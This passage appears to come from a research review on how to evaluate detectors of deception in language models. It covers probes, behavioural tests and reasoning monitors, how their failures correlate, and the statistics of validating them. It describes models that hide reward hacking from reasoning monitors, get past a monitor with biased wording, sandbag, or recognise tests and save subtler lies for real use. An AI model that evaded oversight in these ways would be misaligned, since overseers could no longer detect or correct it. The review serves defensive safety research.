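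Someone monitoring the model through its reasoning could have concluded that hacking was falling when it was rising. If the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and 1,260 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, the number of hacks it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end, but the share had dropped from about 89% to 64%.

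Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output, meaning that the reasoning predicts the output well. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. The method restored some monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less useful, including one that had been trained against a monitor. But reasoning can predict an output without revealing the motive for it. For example, "I will tell the user that the tests passed" predicts the model's report well, whether or not the report is a lie.

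### Would all three fail together?

Probes, behavioural tests and reasoning monitors fail for different reasons, but the repairs depend on one another.

| Detector | How it fails | Repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Its direction or threshold goes stale | Refit it | Lies and honest answers from the current model, with reliable labels |
| Behavioural test | The model recognises it | Make it more realistic, or suppress awareness | A measure of awareness that doesn't rely on what the model says |
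| Reasoning monitor | The model doesn't write the evidence down | Train for informative reasoning, or read activations | Continued training, or a working probe |

How much a combination gains depends on whether the detectors miss the same lies. If two detectors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of lies, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

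With *m*₁ = *m*₂ = 0.3, both detectors miss 9% of lies when their misses are independent and 19.5% when *ρ* is 0.5. Three such detectors would all miss only 2.7% of lies if their misses were independent, but 30% if they always missed the same ones. Either way, extra detectors can add false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, a system that flags a response whenever any detector does could wrongly flag up to 3%.

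Greater capability affects probes, behavioural tests and visible reasoning differently. It lets models do more without written reasoning and may help them recognise tests, but in the 31-model study probes worked better on more capable models, at least for lies told under instruction. Reasoning that a model no longer writes down still has to take place in its activations. Manek found that probes detected evaluation awareness more strongly than it showed in the models' behaviour, so a probe may keep working when the text no longer reveals the reasoning.

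Probes also often depend on the same evidence as the other detectors. To refit a probe to a new model, researchers need to know when that model lied. When the transcript doesn't reveal a lie, they have often relied on the model's written reasoning or its answers to neutral questions. If the model stops writing its secrets down, researchers lose evidence for labelling lies as well as for monitoring. They also use written reasoning to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, so if models reveal less in writing, tests can look more trustworthy than they are.

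Training can also make behavioural tests and reasoning monitors fail together. A model that learned to behave well whenever it might be watched would pass behavioural tests and write harmless reasoning. The reports that models write less when they know of a monitor are consistent with such a habit, but don't show that the models use it to hide anything. Bakker and Anwar's method helped both reasoning monitors and probes predict unsafe responses, which suggests that the two share some of their signal and could lose it together.

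The length of the deception probably matters most. If a model has to plan for hours, keep its story consistent and take complicated actions, each detector has many chances to catch it. But a model can deny a secret in one sentence without any written reasoning, and a behavioural test will find no contradiction if the model recognises the test or gives the same denial everywhere. That leaves only the probe, and trained denials of this kind were among the hardest lies for probes to detect.

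## What evidence would justify trusting a detector on the next model?

Before relying on a detector for a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would want to see it succeed on cases where someone already knows which statements are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that the lack of such cases is the field's main obstacle.

### Strategy, reflex and belief

Strategic deception is hard to tell from a reflex. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale for animal deception that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body, whatever it does. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and only this kind of deception is strategic. The dog's owner can test it by looking sceptical. If the dog keeps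 whining anyway, it is probably following a habit.

The same doubt arises with a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical terms. These summaries got past the monitor, but the model may have planned to conceal its bias or may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. If a deception detector does not flag them, nobody can tell whether it has missed deception.

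Beliefs are hard to establish too. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. A test that compares its answers with and without the prompt would count "I am Qwen" as a lie. But Gemini was very hard to persuade that it wasn't Qwen. In MASK's role-playing scenarios, by contrast, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it call itself Gemini again. The message also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed what the model believed, which would make its answer honest.

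Natural examples could avoid some of these problems, but in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in ordinary use. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since cited several real incidents from 2026 in which agents tried to mislead people while apparently aware that their overseers would object. Someone still has to investigate each incident to find out why the model acted as it did.

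*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models whose Chinese developers trained them to censor political topics. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the relevant facts over ten ordinary answers per question, and 73% after training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. That training contained none of the facts, so the model must have known them already. But this doesn't show that the model recalls these facts when it gives the official version, which could be an automatic response.

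Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, because biologists have documented sophisticated deception in primates and in birds of the crow family. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, and then infer what it believes from its actions. A chat model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and its words are the only evidence of them, but an agent also acts. If the coding agent reports that every test passed and then goes back to repair the failing code, its actions contradict its report.

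They also suggest games of bluff between two equally good players, each of whom should win half the time. If one player gets a detector and starts winning more often, the detector is useful. This test doesn't require anyone to label lies. Researchers would have to vary the games, because a detector could learn which player has a reason to lie instead of when that player is lying.

### The circularity of proving a hidden belief

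Before researchers can test a detector on a lie about a hidden belief, they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing this is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect.

Using a model's written reasoning to label its lies can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its written reasoning reveals 60 of them. A probe catches 54 of those 60 but only 8 of the other 40. Researchers who count only the lies revealed in the reasoning will report that the probe catches 90%, when it catches 62% of all the lies.

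Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief: the conversation states the fact clearly, as a test log does; the model changes its answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie; or the model could not have done well in training without absorbing the belief. All three can mislead, and so can attempts to draw a belief out. Cooney and colleagues note that starting a model's reply with "The answer is" probably leaves its beliefs alone, but starting it with part of the secret might create the belief that researchers are looking for.

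Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights. The creators of three of the families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these groups wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

The circularity also affects how researchers interpret a miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues may be right that their probe missed most of the maths sandbagger's denials because the model didn't believe it had a hidden goal. But if researchers relabel every statement a detector misses as honest, no miss can count against the detector, so they should settle the labels before running it.

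One partial remedy is to test each detector on lies verified by an unrelated method. Researchers could test a probe on lies revealed by the model's written reasoning, and a judge that reads reasoning on lies revealed only by the model's actions. Cooney and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because making a belief visible to one method may make it easier for the others to detect.

### A useful clue or a basis for confidence

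How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues' "weak hope" is that it will provide one clue among many in an audit. For that purpose, the detector can respond to misbehaviour in general, and testers need to show only that a model did something harmful, regardless of what it believed.

The strong hope is that a detector can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control". To test such a detector, testers have to prove what a model believes. The claim would be valuable because evidence of a hidden goal suggests that the model will try again, whereas a single dangerous action can look like a one-off mistake. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods, given how poorly most detectors did on lies that models learned in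 training.

They sketch the argument that such a claim would need. The argument breaks the claim into narrower ones, each resting on evidence or on an assumption that someone must defend. The main evidence is the detector's miss rate in a contest where one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them. The assumptions connect that miss rate to the real model.

Suppose a developer thinks a model is 50% likely to have the goal. The model denies it, and a detector that misses 1% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers doesn't flag the denial. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the goal falls to 1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the test result doesn't carry over to this model, in which case the detector misses all its lies. The overall miss rate is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%, and the probability of the goal falls only to about 10%, twice the limit. More test cases of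 the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't reduce that 10% chance.

A result might not carry over if the model recognises the test. In most tests, a model that does so would behave well, but in a test of a detector it could instead lie clumsily and save its subtler lies for real use. Cooney and colleagues knew of no direct study of this. They think it may be easier to deal with than other kinds of evaluation awareness, because testers can check whether a lie got past the detector and can train a model to evade the detector as well as possible.

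Another reason is that testers have far less computing power than the developers of the largest models. If a large training run produces lies that are harder to detect than any the testers can make, the measured miss rate will be too low.

### A test, step by step

A developer can start by holding out whole kinds of deception, such as sycophancy and sandbagging, and not using them to train the detector or choose its settings. If the detector fails on them, it recognises only the kinds it has seen, and the developer will need examples of each new kind. Every model should be tested on the same held-out kinds. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on instructed lies and tested them on three other kinds, but had data on all three only for Llama. For Gemma they had only lies from a persuasion game, and for Mistral and Qwen only lies told in harmful contexts. A difference in scores between Gemma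 and Qwen could therefore come from the kind of lie rather than the model.

The developer then builds the detector using only earlier models and tests it on later ones. Building it includes choosing the layer, the wording of any follow-up question and the rule for setting the threshold. Casademunt and colleagues tried ten pairs of training instructions for their probes and kept the pair that did best on data that included answers to censored questions. This is a reasonable way to build a probe, but it requires labelled lies from the model being probed. If a method works on the models used to develop it but fails on the next one, its designers probably tuned it too closely to the earlier models.

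The developer tests a frozen and a refitted version of the detector on the new model, using the same cases for both. Each combination of the two results points to a different problem. Jayabahu notes that his comparison of frozen and refitted probes used different sets of cases, so it was only descriptive.

| Frozen version | Refitted version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks and flags well | Works | The detector has carried over |
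| Ranks well, flags badly | Works | Only the threshold has moved |
| Ranks badly | Works | The signal has moved, and each new model will need labelled lies |
| Works | Ranks badly | The new training examples are too few or have wrong labels |
| Ranks badly | Ranks badly | The signal is gone, this method can't read it, or the test labels are wrong |

The middle row covers a frozen probe that needs new weights. The cause is less clear when the frozen and retrained probes both get worse but neither fails. Both got worse in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, for example, and the study doesn't distinguish a change in the signal's direction from a loss of information.

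The developer has to test a detector's threshold separately from its ranking. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a probe to detect whether the answer to a problem was derivable, with a positive score meaning yes. In ten training runs that the study counts as collapses, the frozen probe still ranked the problems well, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score on underivable problems was between +2 and +13, so at the original cut-off of zero it would have classed a typical one as derivable. A developer would have needed to check both the AUROC and the verdicts to see that the probe was still usable but needed a new cut-off.

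Next, the developer varies each suspected artifact separately from the truth. von Klinski and colleagues made false answers more likely than true ones by showing the model earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. They also had a model play someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the team's three tests. A detector that fails has learned a correlation that may not hold in the next model. For example, a probe that treats unlikely text as dishonest would miss the lies of a model that gives them high probability.

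Finally, a separate team prepares new test cases and keeps the labels secret until the detector has classified them, as the organisers of the BOSS steganalysis contest did. The cases should include honest ones that closely resemble the lies, and some lies from models trained to evade the detector. If the detector misses only the lies from those models, it may still be useful as long as the developer never trains or selects models on its score. If it also misses other lies in the test, its builders probably tested it on cases too similar to its training data.

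### What 300 out of 300 would show

If a detector misses a share *m* of lies, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent lies is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Suppose it catches 300 out of 300. Setting (1 − *m*)^300 = 0.05 gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a detector catches all 300 lies in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%, because a detector with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. With one miss in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The developer must also choose the threshold before seeing the results, since any detector can catch every lie if the threshold is low enough.

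The limit applies only to lies like those in the sample, and the lies must be independent. If the sample has 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, and the detector catches either all or none of the variations on a scenario, the sample amounts to only ten trials. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

The number of models limits confidence even more. If a recipe has worked on five successive models, the same calculation shows that its failure rate on later ones could be as high as 45%. Even that bound assumes the next model is a random draw from the same population, while the developer worries that it will be different. An explanation of why the detector works, such as evidence that it detects something deception requires, could justify more confidence than five successes.

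Wrong labels make a perfect score unlikely even for a perfect detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of FIBS labels overall are wrong. If the same share of the 300 supposed lies were actually honest, a perfect detector would flag all 300 only about 11% of the time. A near miss is therefore a reason to check the labels, using a procedure the developer fixed in advance.

Establishing a low false positive rate takes far more cases. In the earlier example with 100 lies in a million responses, the rate had to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the flags to be right. To show that with 95% confidence, a detector would have to produce no false alarms on about 31,500 independent honest responses.

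### Where researchers agree

About 25 researchers from AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent organisations met in February 2026 to discuss how to evaluate deception detectors. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that a study should explain how it established the truth and what changes would stop its method from working. They also wanted every study to specify what its detector looks for, which inputs it tested, and how well the method works on data unlike its training data.

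They were less demanding about tests on models of different capability, which five voted to require and ten called a useful extra. One group thought a result on a model with 2 billion parameters was probably useless, while others would still value a result on a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Seven wanted to require studies to state their intended balance between missed lies and false alarms, five called this a useful extra and two wanted neither.

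The sharpest disagreement with Cooney and colleagues' argument is over training against the detector. Nine of the 16 participants who voted wanted to drop this from the list, and only two wanted to require it. Several saw it as a separate research question and too much to ask of every paper. That is reasonable for a paper that introduces a method, but a developer who plans to rely on a detector for the next model needs to know how well it works under both greater capability and training pressure. The participants themselves wanted a higher standard for safety claims about a deployed model than for exploratory research.

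In the participants' favourite test, one team trains a model to carry out a secret task without setting off a second team's monitor, and the second team may question the model. One discussion group also wanted researchers to report which kinds of pressure a detector had withstood, not just whether it passed. The participants gave low ratings to simple transcripts of instructed lies, which they considered too easy or too unrealistic to be informative. By that standard, the finding that detectors work better on more capable models is weaker than its sample of 31 models makes it look, because all 31 lied under instruction.
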